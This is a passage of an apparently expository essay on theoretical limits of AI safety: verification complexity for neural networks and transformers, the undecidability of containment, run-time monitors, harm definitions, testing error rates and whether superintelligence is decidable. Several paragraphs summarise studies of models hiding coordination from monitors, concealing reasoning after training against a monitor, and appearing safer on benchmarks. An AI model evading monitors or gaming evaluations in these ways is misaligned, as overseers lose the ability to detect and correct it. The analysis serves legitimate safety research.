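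The reason is that ReLUs can do logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both of them are 1, so it computes "x and y". Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes "x or y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and finding an input that makes it output 1 means finding a way to make the formula true. This is the classic NP-complete problem. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

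A verifier can treat each ReLU as two cases, one where it passes its value on and one where it returns 0. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n ReLUs can produce 2^n combinations. In the same paper as the hardness theorem, Katz and colleagues also verified properties of networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They worked with 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, or about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Their algorithm split a ReLU into two cases only when it had to. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

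Verifiers have improved much since then, and a yearly competition compares the best ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware. A verifier called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). It tries to prove that a function F is positive for every input in some range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that it finds a simpler, linear function that is never greater than F and checks whether the lowest value of that function is positive. If it isn't, the verifier splits the range and tries again.

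Take F(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x + ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1:

1. ReLU(x) is never negative, so F(x) is at least 0.3 − 0.5x. At x = 1 this bound is −0.2, so it doesn't prove that F is positive.
2. Split the range at 0. If x is 0 or less, ReLU(x) is 0, so F(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.3.
3. If x is 0 or more, ReLU(x) is x, so F(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, which is also at least 0.3.

These few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs. On a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN can work on tens of thousands of such pieces at once. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports results from using it on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

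Researchers usually ask such tools to prove *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to one given picture will alter how the network classifies it. This guarantee is much narrower than the ones about aircraft, because it covers only slight variations of that picture. Many studies still begin with small images of handwritten digits because verification takes so much computing. Large language models have billions of parameters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of today's verifiers.

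### Hard inputs and hard machines

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that deciding whether an AI is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. For any logical formula, we can build a machine that reads a true-or-false value for each variable and does harm if those values make the formula false. The machine is safe if and only if the formula is true for all possible values, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Yao concludes from this and four other arguments that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

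Yao also claims that the problem stays hard if we tolerate a small error rate, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a machine can have. A machine that meets such a tolerance must make no errors at all, so we are still demanding perfection. Yao's threshold for hardness shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive, so for complex systems one error in a billion, a plausible standard for dangerous applications, ends up above the threshold, not below it as Yao argues. Testers could even check that standard by experiment, since about three billion random tests without a failure would give them 95% confidence that the machine meets it, provided the tests resemble what the machine will encounter in use.

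Yao gives a good reason to doubt that assumption for a capable AI. Programmers use algorithms that are slow in the worst case if they are fast on average. But a powerful AI with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and a single failure might be catastrophic.

This is a strong reason to demand that a machine be safe on every input, but not to demand a verifier that works on every machine, which is what the hardness theorem is about. A verifier might fail on a machine built from a complicated logical formula, yet prove that another machine is safe on all its inputs, including those an adversary would choose. Katz and colleagues gave such proofs for the aircraft networks, without assuming that dangerous encounters are rare.

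Someone could deliberately build a machine that is hard to verify. Yao describes one whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding the trigger would require breaking the cryptography. A sound verifier would refuse to certify this machine, but it might also have to refuse a harmless one that looked the same. Nobody knows whether large trained networks are nearly as hard to verify as machines designed to be hard.

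Agarwal's trilemma is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast (running in polynomial time), though it can have any two of these properties. Reluplex is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A verifier that certifies only what it can prove quickly is sound and fast. One that approves everything is complete and fast, but useless. If NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, the trilemma follows from the theorem of Katz and colleagues.

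Agarwal claims that a second, independent barrier leads to the same result, because a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. In Agarwal's example, a machine outputs 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Machines with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them. But Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the machine itself, and a verifier that reads the threshold needs no tests. The second barrier therefore applies only to verifiers limited to checking outputs.

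### Prompts too long for anyone to write

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They prove that deciding whether a given transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete when the text can have any length. If "accept" stands for "do harm", this is the problem of deciding whether a harmful prompt exists.

The proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check a long text. The transformer can check that a text lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order by comparing each number with the one before it. For N-digit numbers, the shortest text that passes has 2^N entries, but the transformer hardly needs to grow. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange many such lists as the rows of a table and have the transformer also compare each entry with the one above it. The table can record a complete run of a Turing machine that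 uses 2^N squares of tape, and such a machine can count to 2^(2^N). The shortest text that the transformer accepts can therefore have at least 2^(2^N) symbols. For N = 8, this is more than 10^77.

Nobody could ever type such a prompt, and no context window could hold it. If the window has a modest fixed length, any harmful prompt is short enough to write down, and we can check it by running the model on it. The problem is then no harder than NP. On the other hand, if the text can have any length and the precision has no fixed limit either, the problem becomes undecidable for transformers with *softmax* attention, the standard kind, as Bergsträßer and colleagues report from work by Marco Sälzer and others. The difficulty therefore depends on which limits we ignore:

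| What has a fixed limit | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Length of text and precision | In NP |
| Precision only | EXPSPACE-complete (for the simplified transformers) |
| Neither | Undecidable (for softmax attention) |

Real models belong in the first row, where verification is in NP. Problems in NP can be very hard, so a verifier that is both fast and complete may not be possible, but all of them are decidable.

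### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite hardware is no escape even in principle. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about *finite structures*. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and a list of which ones are connected. The sentence "every computer is connected to another" is true in some of these structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof is another reduction from the halting problem:

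1. For any Turing machine T, write a sentence that describes a complete run of T. The objects are moments in time and squares of tape, and the relations give T's state, its position and the symbol on each square at each moment. The sentence states that the run starts correctly, follows T's rules and reaches a halting state.
2. If T halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If T never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure.
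3. So the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that could recognise such sentences would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration. He grants that exhaustive search can settle whether a safety property holds in one fixed configuration, but certifying that it holds in all of them is undecidable. He thinks a self-improving AI needs certification for all of them, because nobody knows which configuration it will turn itself into. He concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt, as Melo and colleagues want to do, only moves the problem from the single machine to the set of possible configurations.

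It is hard to see who would need a certificate that covers every finite structure. A data centre's operator needs one for the machine in it. If the AI might spread to other computers, the certificate has to cover larger systems, but any upper limit on their size, such as all the computer memory ever manufactured, leaves only finitely many systems to cover. Checking them one by one would be hopeless, but this is again a problem of intractability rather than undecidability. The operator could also require a new proof before the AI moves to new hardware, as for any other self-modification.

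People sometimes want a guarantee for every size, and they can often get one. For example, programmers prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because it only rules out a single algorithm that decides every sentence.

### Großmann's case against a solution

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann uses many of these results to argue that alignment, making AI systems act as people intend, is "not solvable". He means that even if we agree on exactly what a system should do, we generally can't build or certify one that will do it under open-ended conditions. He cites Katz and colleagues, Bergsträßer and colleagues, Agarwal and Yao for the limits of verification. But he concedes that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He also accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are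 achievable under restricted conditions.

He defends using worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases too. As with Yao, this is true of the situations a machine may encounter, but it doesn't mean we need a method for certifying every machine. The complexity results therefore do little to show that nobody can verify the particular systems we would want to use.

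Großmann's other reasons don't depend on computability, and they are better. Developers train models on imperfect stand-ins for what they want, such as human ratings, and a model may learn to score well without doing what its developers intended. Useful knowledge can also be dangerous. Großmann imagines a model writing a secure chat application that notices a previously unknown flaw in popular software. The model avoids the flaw, but its unusual workaround shows attackers where to look.

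He also argues that rare failures add up when people use a system on a large scale. In Yao's example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to relying on proof, because a proved property never fails as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Großmann doubts that anyone could model an open and changing world accurately enough, a difficulty that the proposals for AI with guarantees also face.

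## Whether harm must be predicted perfectly in advance

A verifier gives its verdict before anyone runs the program, and so does the Control procedure that Alfonseca and colleagues define. An operator who can't get a reliable verdict could instead watch the machine and stop it when it is about to do harm, or accept a verdict that is occasionally wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues list tripwires among the known control methods, but their proof doesn't cover watching the machine and stopping it. They treat an occasionally wrong verdict as the best anyone can hope for.

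### Stopping HaltHarm at its second line

A *run-time monitor* watches a program as it runs and stops it before a forbidden act. HaltHarm, the program in the proof of Theorem 1, runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). Suppose a monitor checks each instruction just before the computer executes it, and shuts the program down if the instruction is HarmHumans(). If T halts, the monitor shuts HaltHarm down before it does harm, and if T runs forever, the monitor never intervenes. No one is harmed in either case, and we don't have to work out whether T halts. The same monitor works for every program whose only way of doing harm is to call HarmHumans(), and it doesn't interfere with the harmless ones.

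Preventing harm is therefore possible in this setting even though predicting it is not. Whether containment is possible depends on which of the 2021 paper's two definitions is used. Under the definition in its list of terms, a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world "when there is a reason to predict" that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The monitor arguably meets this definition for HaltHarm, because HaltHarm's only act in the world is HarmHumans(), and there is a strong reason to predict harm when that is the next instruction.

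The containment problem is stricter, because Control(R, D) must either allow a whole run or disable it. Suppose a program sends a friendly email, then runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans(). Control must block the email if T halts and let it go out if T runs forever, so it would have to solve the halting problem. Under this definition, "containment is incomputable" does follow from "harm is undecidable", at least for a machine that can behave like HaltHarm. But the monitor lets the email go out in both cases and stops only the harm, which would satisfy most operators. They would need the stricter control only if nobody could stop the harm when the program attempted it.

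Großmann says the 2021 theorem shows that it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm. This is misleading, because the theorem is about predicting what a whole run will do, and checking whether the next instruction is HarmHumans() is trivial. No algorithm can tell in every case, at any point during a run, whether the program will do harm later, since the rest of the run is just another program with an input. But a monitor that can stop the program just before it executes HarmHumans() doesn't need that prediction.

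### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and terminate it. Any such rule has to meet three conditions:

- Each run either obeys the rule or breaks it, regardless of what the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
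- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. One example is "never call HarmHumans()". Another is "never send a message after reading a file", which a monitor can enforce by recording whether the program has read a file.

Some important rules fail these conditions. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on how it would have behaved if the secret had been different, so no single run can show whether it does. The rule that every paying customer must eventually be served also fails, because however long a customer has waited, the service might still come. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else once a customer has paid, but the seller can obey that restriction by doing nothing.

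*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods. The first is *static analysis*, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs and must decide in finite time. It can enforce exactly the decidable rules, such as "stops within 100 steps". Harm and Control are static analyses, so they cannot work for undecidable rules. A monitor can enforce almost all the rules that static analysis can, because it can do the analysis as soon as the program starts. It can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as one that forbids a program from ever writing to the part of a disk that the computer starts from. Predicting whether a program will ever do this is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to do it and then stop it.

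A monitor can enforce a rule only if an algorithm can confirm every violation of it. "Never do harm" meets this condition in the idealised setting, where the harming problem is semi-decidable. The monitor doesn't have to confirm that a program is harmless, because it lets harmless programs run.

The other method is *program rewriting*, which changes a program before it runs. The new program must obey the rule, and if the old one already obeyed it, the two must behave alike. We can rewrite HaltHarm by replacing HarmHumans() with an instruction to stop. Rewriting can also enforce rules that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file, and that comparison might never end. A rewriter can alter the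 program so that any directory listing it requests omits the file's name. A program that would have ignored the file then behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can, so there is no need to determine which kind the program is. Melo and colleagues' filter, which releases only the outputs a judge accepts, works similarly.

### When the last chance to stop comes before the harm

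A monitor needs control over the program it watches. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because it can stop the program but not the clock. It can enforce a limit measured in program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

The same problem arises when a machine does harm by failing to act. If a program runs a reactor's cooling system, terminating the program could cause an accident. Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor whose only power is to terminate programs can't enforce a rule against terminating. It would need another response, such as handing the cooling system to a simpler backup program, and someone would have to make sure the backup was safe.

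The monitor must also be out of the program's reach, and it must detect every forbidden act. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if whoever writes it has thought of every way to send one. This is a serious worry with a superintelligence, which might well find a way its builders overlooked, and OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without being superintelligent.

Sometimes the monitor can detect a violation only when it is too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor can detect this, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this without holding up programs that really have finished, the monitor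 would have to determine, at the moment of the signal, whether the program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

An AI that can send code to other people's computers puts its monitor in the same position. Suppose the AI uploads HaltHarm, together with T and I, to an unmonitored computer, which runs it. People come to harm if and only if T halts, and the upload is the last act the monitor can stop. To block all the harmful uploads and none of the harmless ones, the monitor would have to solve the harming problem. The undecidability theorem applies in full here, and an operator would have good reason to want the stricter kind of control.

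The operator can still have the monitor block every upload that lacks a proof of safety. An operator can always forbid more than she needs to, and a monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces the original one, though this makes the machine less useful. A monitor for an AI that sends ordinary letters has a different difficulty. Whether a letter leads to harm depends on what its reader does, and the monitor would have to predict this from incomplete knowledge of the reader.

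Harm can also build up from many small steps. A monitor for a medical pump can catch this by keeping a running total of the doses, because someone has decided which total matters. Monitoring is harder when nobody knows in advance what to add up. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and others showing that a person can combine individually safe answers from a language model to obtain harmful information. If the person spreads the questions across several accounts or several companies' models, each monitor may receive only some of them.

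### What counts as harm

Real machines have no instruction like HarmHumans(), whose name identifies it as harmful. The same command to open a valve may water a field or flood a village. A monitor therefore needs a definition of harm that it can apply to the commands it checks.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formally defines harm by comparing how well a person fared with how well she would have fared if the machine had taken some default action. Let the numbers U and V measure these two outcomes, respectively. The harm is then max(0, V − U), which is V − U if she would have been better off under the default and zero if not. Since nobody can observe V, we have to average over the values it might have had.

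Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 40% of patients and does nothing for the other 60%, half of whom die. Drug B cures 70% and kills 30%. With either drug, 70% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, drug A harms nobody, but drug B harms 15% of patients, assuming that half of those it kills would otherwise have survived. A machine that compared only survival rates would rate the two drugs equally.

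A monitor applying this definition can observe the dose and perhaps the patient's death, but it has to estimate V, which describes something that never happened. That requires a causal model, which describes how outcomes depend on actions and is as hard to write for an open world as the world models in the proposals for AI with guarantees. Whether the machine has done harm also depends on the default. A machine that stands by while a patient dies has harmed her if the default is to treat her, but not if the default is to do nothing. People have to choose the default, and they can't derive it from computability theory.

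Anyone defining harm also has to decide how far into the future to look. Großmann imagines that an AI had invented the transformer in 2000. Nobody would have objected at the time, but if transformers later contributed to severe harm, a definition based on eventual outcomes would classify the invention as harmful in retrospect. He suggests fixing the standard in advance, as in negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. A monitor needs such a standard anyway, because it can't wait for the eventual outcome.

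Even with a good definition of harm, a monitor may fail to recognise it. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and others that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. He also cites studies that found that monitoring is less reliable when agents know someone is watching, and that agents can hide their coordination in innocent-looking messages. These findings are better reasons to distrust monitors than Theorem 1 is.

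### Accepting some error

The other way to relax the requirement is to tolerate mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, we will have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a sound verifier errs only by rejecting harmless machines. So although the theorem implies that any procedure must sometimes fail to give the right verdict, it doesn't imply that harmful machines must sometimes be approved.

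An error rate also has to be a share of something. Suppose we give every combination of a program and an input some probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Some finite list of cases then accounts for more than 99.9999% of the total, and a table with the right answers for that list is an algorithm with an error rate below one in a million. A longer table can make the error rate as small as we like, but not zero if every case has a positive probability, because no algorithm can be right about every case. Their phrase is correct on this reading, but it isn't very reassuring, because nobody knows how to fill in the table.

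Alfonseca and colleagues cite two works on approximate solutions. In the first, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) argue that the halting problem matters in practice because people increasingly rely on huge programs and need to detect those that stall. The second describes a method that uses running times to guess whether a program will halt. Roughly, we assume some distribution for the running times of programs that halt, calculate the time by which 99% of them would have stopped, and guess that any program still running then will never stop. If the assumption is correct, the method misjudges only 1% of the programs that halt. But for a program like HaltHarm, this is the dangerous kind of error, because the program does its harm after the examiner has cleared it. No computable waiting time eliminates the error, because busy beavers eventually outlast every such limit.

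### Random programs and useful ones

We can ask how common the hard cases are among programs of a given size. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, give a surprisingly cheerful answer. They describe an algorithm that settles the halting problem for nearly all Turing machines, in the sense that the share of n-state machines it settles approaches 100% as n grows. Their machines have a tape with a left end, and a machine breaks down if its head moves past that end. The proof goes like this:

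1. A randomly chosen machine with very many states will probably take many steps before it returns to a state it has already been in.
2. Until then, it uses a new rule at every step, so it is equally likely to move left or right.
3. A head that moves at random like this will, with probability 1, eventually fall off the left end.
4. Nearly all machines with enough states therefore break down before they repeat a state. The algorithm can detect this by running an n-state machine for at most n steps.

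The algorithm succeeds because nearly all of these machines are useless. The proof also fails if the tape is endless in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov have a much weaker result for those machines, that about 13.5% have no rule leading to the halting state and so never halt. (An n-state machine has 2n rules, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1) of leading to that state, and the chance that none does approaches 1/e² as n grows.) They add that if C++ programs with syntax errors counted as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial.

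Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, look for results that depend less on such details. They consider *optimal* programming languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They count an algorithm as failing on a program if it gives the wrong answer or no answer, and they study its failure rate among all programs of up to n bits. They prove the following:

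- For each algorithm, the failure rate stays above some positive level once n is large enough.
- There is one positive level that every algorithm's failure rate reaches again and again, at infinitely many lengths.
- For any level above zero, however low, some algorithm gets down to it at infinitely many lengths.

So for these languages, we can make the failure rate arbitrarily small at lengths we pick, but not at every sufficiently large length. The first two limits still apply if the algorithm can make random choices.

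The proof depends on the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew this number could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. She could then list everything the halting programs output and find a string that isn't on the list. No program of up to n bits outputs this string, but she computed it from the number, so the number must take about n bits to describe. Suppose an algorithm fails on only one program in 2^d. Counting its "yes" answers gives nearly the right number, and correcting the count takes only about n − d bits. If d were large, this description of the number would be too short, so the failure rate can't be too small.

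Bienvenu and colleagues also consider algorithms that, like sound verifiers, may refuse to answer but are never wrong. In some optimal languages, such an algorithm can refuse as small a share of programs as we like at infinitely many lengths. Other optimal languages meet a slightly stronger condition, which is that a program can translate code from any other language into them, adding at most a fixed number of bits. In those languages, every such algorithm must refuse at least a fixed share of programs at all large lengths.

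All these rates are for programs picked at random, but training selects an AI program because it performs well, and would never select a machine that falls off its tape. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these rates about the programs people would want to run. Suppose that only one program in 10^100 does anything useful. An algorithm could be wrong about every useful program and still have an error rate of 10^−100, if it was right about all the others. It could also have a very high error rate overall despite being right about every useful program.

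Training can also make a monitor less reliable. Großmann cites studies in which monitoring a model's written reasoning helped researchers detect hidden misbehaviour. However, training the model against the monitor could lead it to conceal what it was doing. The monitor's error rate before that training would then be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

### Forecasting what no algorithm can decide

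Someone who can't decide whether a program will halt can still give a probability that it will. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. The paper treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, which the algorithm sets so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

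The paper proves several things about what happens when the algorithm forecasts an endless list of programs, one after another, provided that a computer can generate the list efficiently:

- If every program on the list halts, the probabilities it gives to their halting approach 1. This is true even if the programs take far longer to halt than the algorithm takes to make its forecasts.
- If the axioms prove of each program that it never halts, the probabilities approach 0.
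- If none of the programs halts but the axioms can't prove this, the probabilities that they halt *within a given time* still approach 0. The time limit may grow from one program to the next as fast as any computable function.

The third result is the most useful for an examiner. Suppose that each program on the list does harm if it halts, and that none ever halts. The examiner may never be able to prove that none halts, but the algorithm will learn to assign a low probability to harm within a thousand years, or within any other period she can compute, which would be enough for most purposes.

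But these results concern the long run, and they don't establish how many programs the algorithm must process before its forecasts are good. They also don't guarantee a good forecast for any one program. If the axioms can't prove that a particular program never halts, the probability the algorithm assigns to its halting stays above zero forever, even if the program is harmless. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

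### What a million clean tests show

In practice, developers estimate error rates by testing. Suppose a machine fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3 in a million, the probability of passing a million tests is about 5%. A machine with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass them all. So after a million tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million.

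At 100 million decisions a day, even a failure rate of 3 in a million means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests don't show that it is. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, we would need 300 million clean tests, and for one failure in ten years, about 1.1 trillion.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which they don't if the machine can recognise them. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and others, who trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that training on such descriptions can make a model look safer than it is. He also warns that an AI that can copy itself could spread a single failure to many other systems.

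Testing and monitoring can support each other. If a monitor stopped 99% of failures, the 300 a day would fall to 3. But a developer who measures that 99% in tests has to assume that the monitor will do equally well in use, and an unfamiliar situation might mislead the machine and its monitor at once. This problem doesn't arise for a rule that a monitor can enforce outright. Suppose a machine must never send a command to a laboratory that makes DNA. If every command has to pass through a working monitor, the monitor blocks all the forbidden ones, whether the machine makes a hundred decisions a day or 100 million.

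## The argument that a machine's superiority cannot be known in advance

Proofs, monitors and long runs of tests take a lot of resources, and people will want the strictest ones for machines that surpass them, so it would help to know which machines those are. But Alfonseca and colleagues argue that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

In a single paragraph, they argue that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is superintelligent. Some programs display superintelligence and others don't, and by Rice's theorem, they write, any property of a Turing machine that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. The Max Planck Society said in its press release that the researchers had demonstrated this conclusion.

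Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem without its restriction to semantic properties, which textbook versions include. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states it for any non-trivial property "concerning the behaviour" of Turing machines. The omission doesn't affect the result about harm, which has its own proof. But the claim about superintelligence rests on Rice's theorem alone, so it fails if superintelligence isn't a semantic property. Their other examples are all semantic, such as whether a machine accepts any input at all or accepts exactly one, as a password checker should, but superintelligence is a less obvious case.

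### Traits of machines and properties of functions

Fox wrote his 2024 paper largely to answer this argument. He distinguishes a *property*, which is a set of functions, from a *trait*, which is a set of machines. Giving the Fibonacci numbers is a property, since it describes a function that infinitely many machines compute, while giving each number within a thousand steps is a trait that only some of those machines have.

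A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Otherwise it is syntactic. Fox's Theorem 3, which he calls Rice's theorem for traits, is that a semantic trait is undecidable if some machines have it and others lack it. This is Rice's ordinary theorem in new terms, since a semantic trait always corresponds to a set of functions.

A syntactic trait may be decidable or undecidable. An algorithm can decide whether a machine has an even number of states, but no algorithm can decide whether a machine has an even number of states *and* stops on every input. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given machine stops on every input, first adding an unused state if the machine had an odd number of them.

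Fox looks for a condition that guarantees a syntactic trait is undecidable. He divides the machines that have a trait into two groups. The *semantic part* contains each machine whose equivalents (the machines that compute the same function) all have the trait as well, and the *syntactic part* contains the rest. His Theorem 8 is that a trait is undecidable if its semantic part isn't empty and its syntactic part contains at least one machine but only finitely many. The proof is short:

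1. Suppose that an algorithm decides the trait.
2. List the machines in the syntactic part in a table, which is possible because there are finitely many.
3. To find out whether a machine is in the semantic part, run the algorithm on it and then check the table. The machine is in the semantic part if the algorithm returns "yes" and the table doesn't contain it.
4. This procedure decides the semantic part. But the semantic part is itself a semantic trait that some machines have and others lack, so Theorem 3 rules the procedure out.

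The theorem is correct but narrow. It covers only traits that are semantic except for a finite number of exceptions. One such trait is "computes the Fibonacci numbers or is this particular pocket calculator".

### A year for every answer

Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each query. It would compute the same function as a fast version, but he thinks people would be less willing to call it intelligent. If he is right, two machines can compute the same function even though only one of them is intelligent. Intelligence would then be a syntactic trait, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

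His Proposition 9 generalizes the point. A trait is *time-bounded* if some computable function of the input's length limits how many steps any machine with the trait can take. Adding pointless loops slows a machine down without changing the function it computes. So every machine with a time-bounded trait has an equivalent that is too slow to have it, and the trait must be syntactic. The same argument applies to limits on memory or any other resource that a machine can waste.

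Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded. He is more confident that superintelligence is time-bounded, because a superintelligent machine would have to beat people at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, in which each player has less than three minutes for the whole game. He concludes that inferring undecidability from Rice's theorem alone is a logical error, though he doesn't claim that superintelligence is decidable. He also concludes that the question will stay unsettled until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

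He suggests that Theorem 8 might still show intelligence to be undecidable if the syntactic part of intelligence is finite. But this can't work if his own conjecture is true, because every machine with a time-bounded trait has a slower equivalent without it. The semantic part would then be empty, and Theorem 8 requires a non-empty one.

The conjecture also conflicts with Bostrom's view, which Fox cites, that every superintelligence must be a universal machine. Strictly speaking, a universal machine cannot be time-bounded, because a time-bounded machine stops on every input and a universal machine runs forever when its input is a program that runs forever. A time-bounded superintelligence could still run any program for as long as its time limit allowed and then report that it had run out of time, which is probably all anyone would ask of it.

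A program's speed depends on the hardware as well as the code. A program that takes a year per answer on one computer would take about a minute on a computer half a million times faster. Fox counts steps, whose number is the same on both computers, but someone waiting for an answer cares about minutes. If superintelligence requires speed in this everyday sense, even a complete understanding of the code wouldn't be enough to recognise it.

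### Contained, moral and corrigible machines

Fox analyses other traits in the same way. He calls a machine *contained* if it never leaks information that people could use to do serious harm. He reads Alfonseca and colleagues as considering only what a machine outputs, which would make containment semantic. But a machine might write a dangerous string on its tape, erase it, and then do its normal work. The string would not affect its output, but anyone watching the tape could have copied it. Fox therefore also requires that the machine leak no such information while it works, which makes containment syntactic.

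He concludes that containment may be decidable. This goes too far, because the reduction that Alfonseca and colleagues used for harm also applies to containment if the program prints a dangerous string instead of calling HarmHumans(). The reduction only requires that running a Turing machine leaks nothing by itself.

Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but for a weaker reason. He cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined machine and talked his way out in three of five games. This is evidence that people can fail as guards, but it has no bearing on whether an algorithm could tell contained programs from uncontained ones.

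Speed also matters for *moral* machines. Fox describes a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist, and hitting a car full of elderly people head-on. If the algorithm deliberates for too long, the bus goes over the cliff, which Fox considers the worst of the three outcomes. He argues that a machine that almost always decides too late isn't moral, however good its decisions would have been, and he conjectures that morality is time-bounded too. He also says we might want *corrigible* machines, which accept correction from people, but he doesn't analyse them.

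Fox ends by advising that our requirements for a machine include at least one about how it works. If they all concern only its outputs, Rice's theorem guarantees that no algorithm can recognise the machines we want. The advice is reasonable, but following it may not help. For example, no algorithm can recognise the machines that stop on every input and have an even number of states, even though the second condition concerns how a machine works.

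### A fast machine that fails on long questions

Fox's reply rules out one proof that superintelligence is undecidable, but another might succeed. A direct reduction, which Fox doesn't consider, shows what such a proof would need. The reduction adapts the clocked machine C, which always halts, although no algorithm can decide whether machines like it are harmless.

Let A be a fast, superintelligent program that answers questions. For any Turing machine T and input I, build a program K that does the following:

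1. Read the question and let n be its length.
2. Simulate T on I for n steps.
3. If T hasn't stopped by then, answer the question as A would. If it has, answer "I don't know".

K is nearly as fast as A, because simulating n steps adds little to the time A needs to read and answer a question of length n. If T never stops, K answers every question as A does. If T stops after 5,000 steps, K is as good as A on questions with fewer than 5,000 symbols and useless on all others. So if a superintelligence must be competent at questions of every length, K is superintelligent exactly when T never stops. An algorithm that recognised superintelligence in every program, or even just in every fast one, would then solve the halting problem.

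The argument makes three assumptions:

- At least one superintelligent program exists. (If none did, an algorithm that always answered "no" would be right.)
- A program remains superintelligent if it becomes slightly slower and has a clock in its code.
- Superintelligence requires competence on questions of every length.

The last of these is the easiest to dispute. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, and people can't read questions of unlimited length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about seven billion words in eighty years. If a machine only has to outdo people on questions a person could finish reading, K's failures on longer questions may not count against it.

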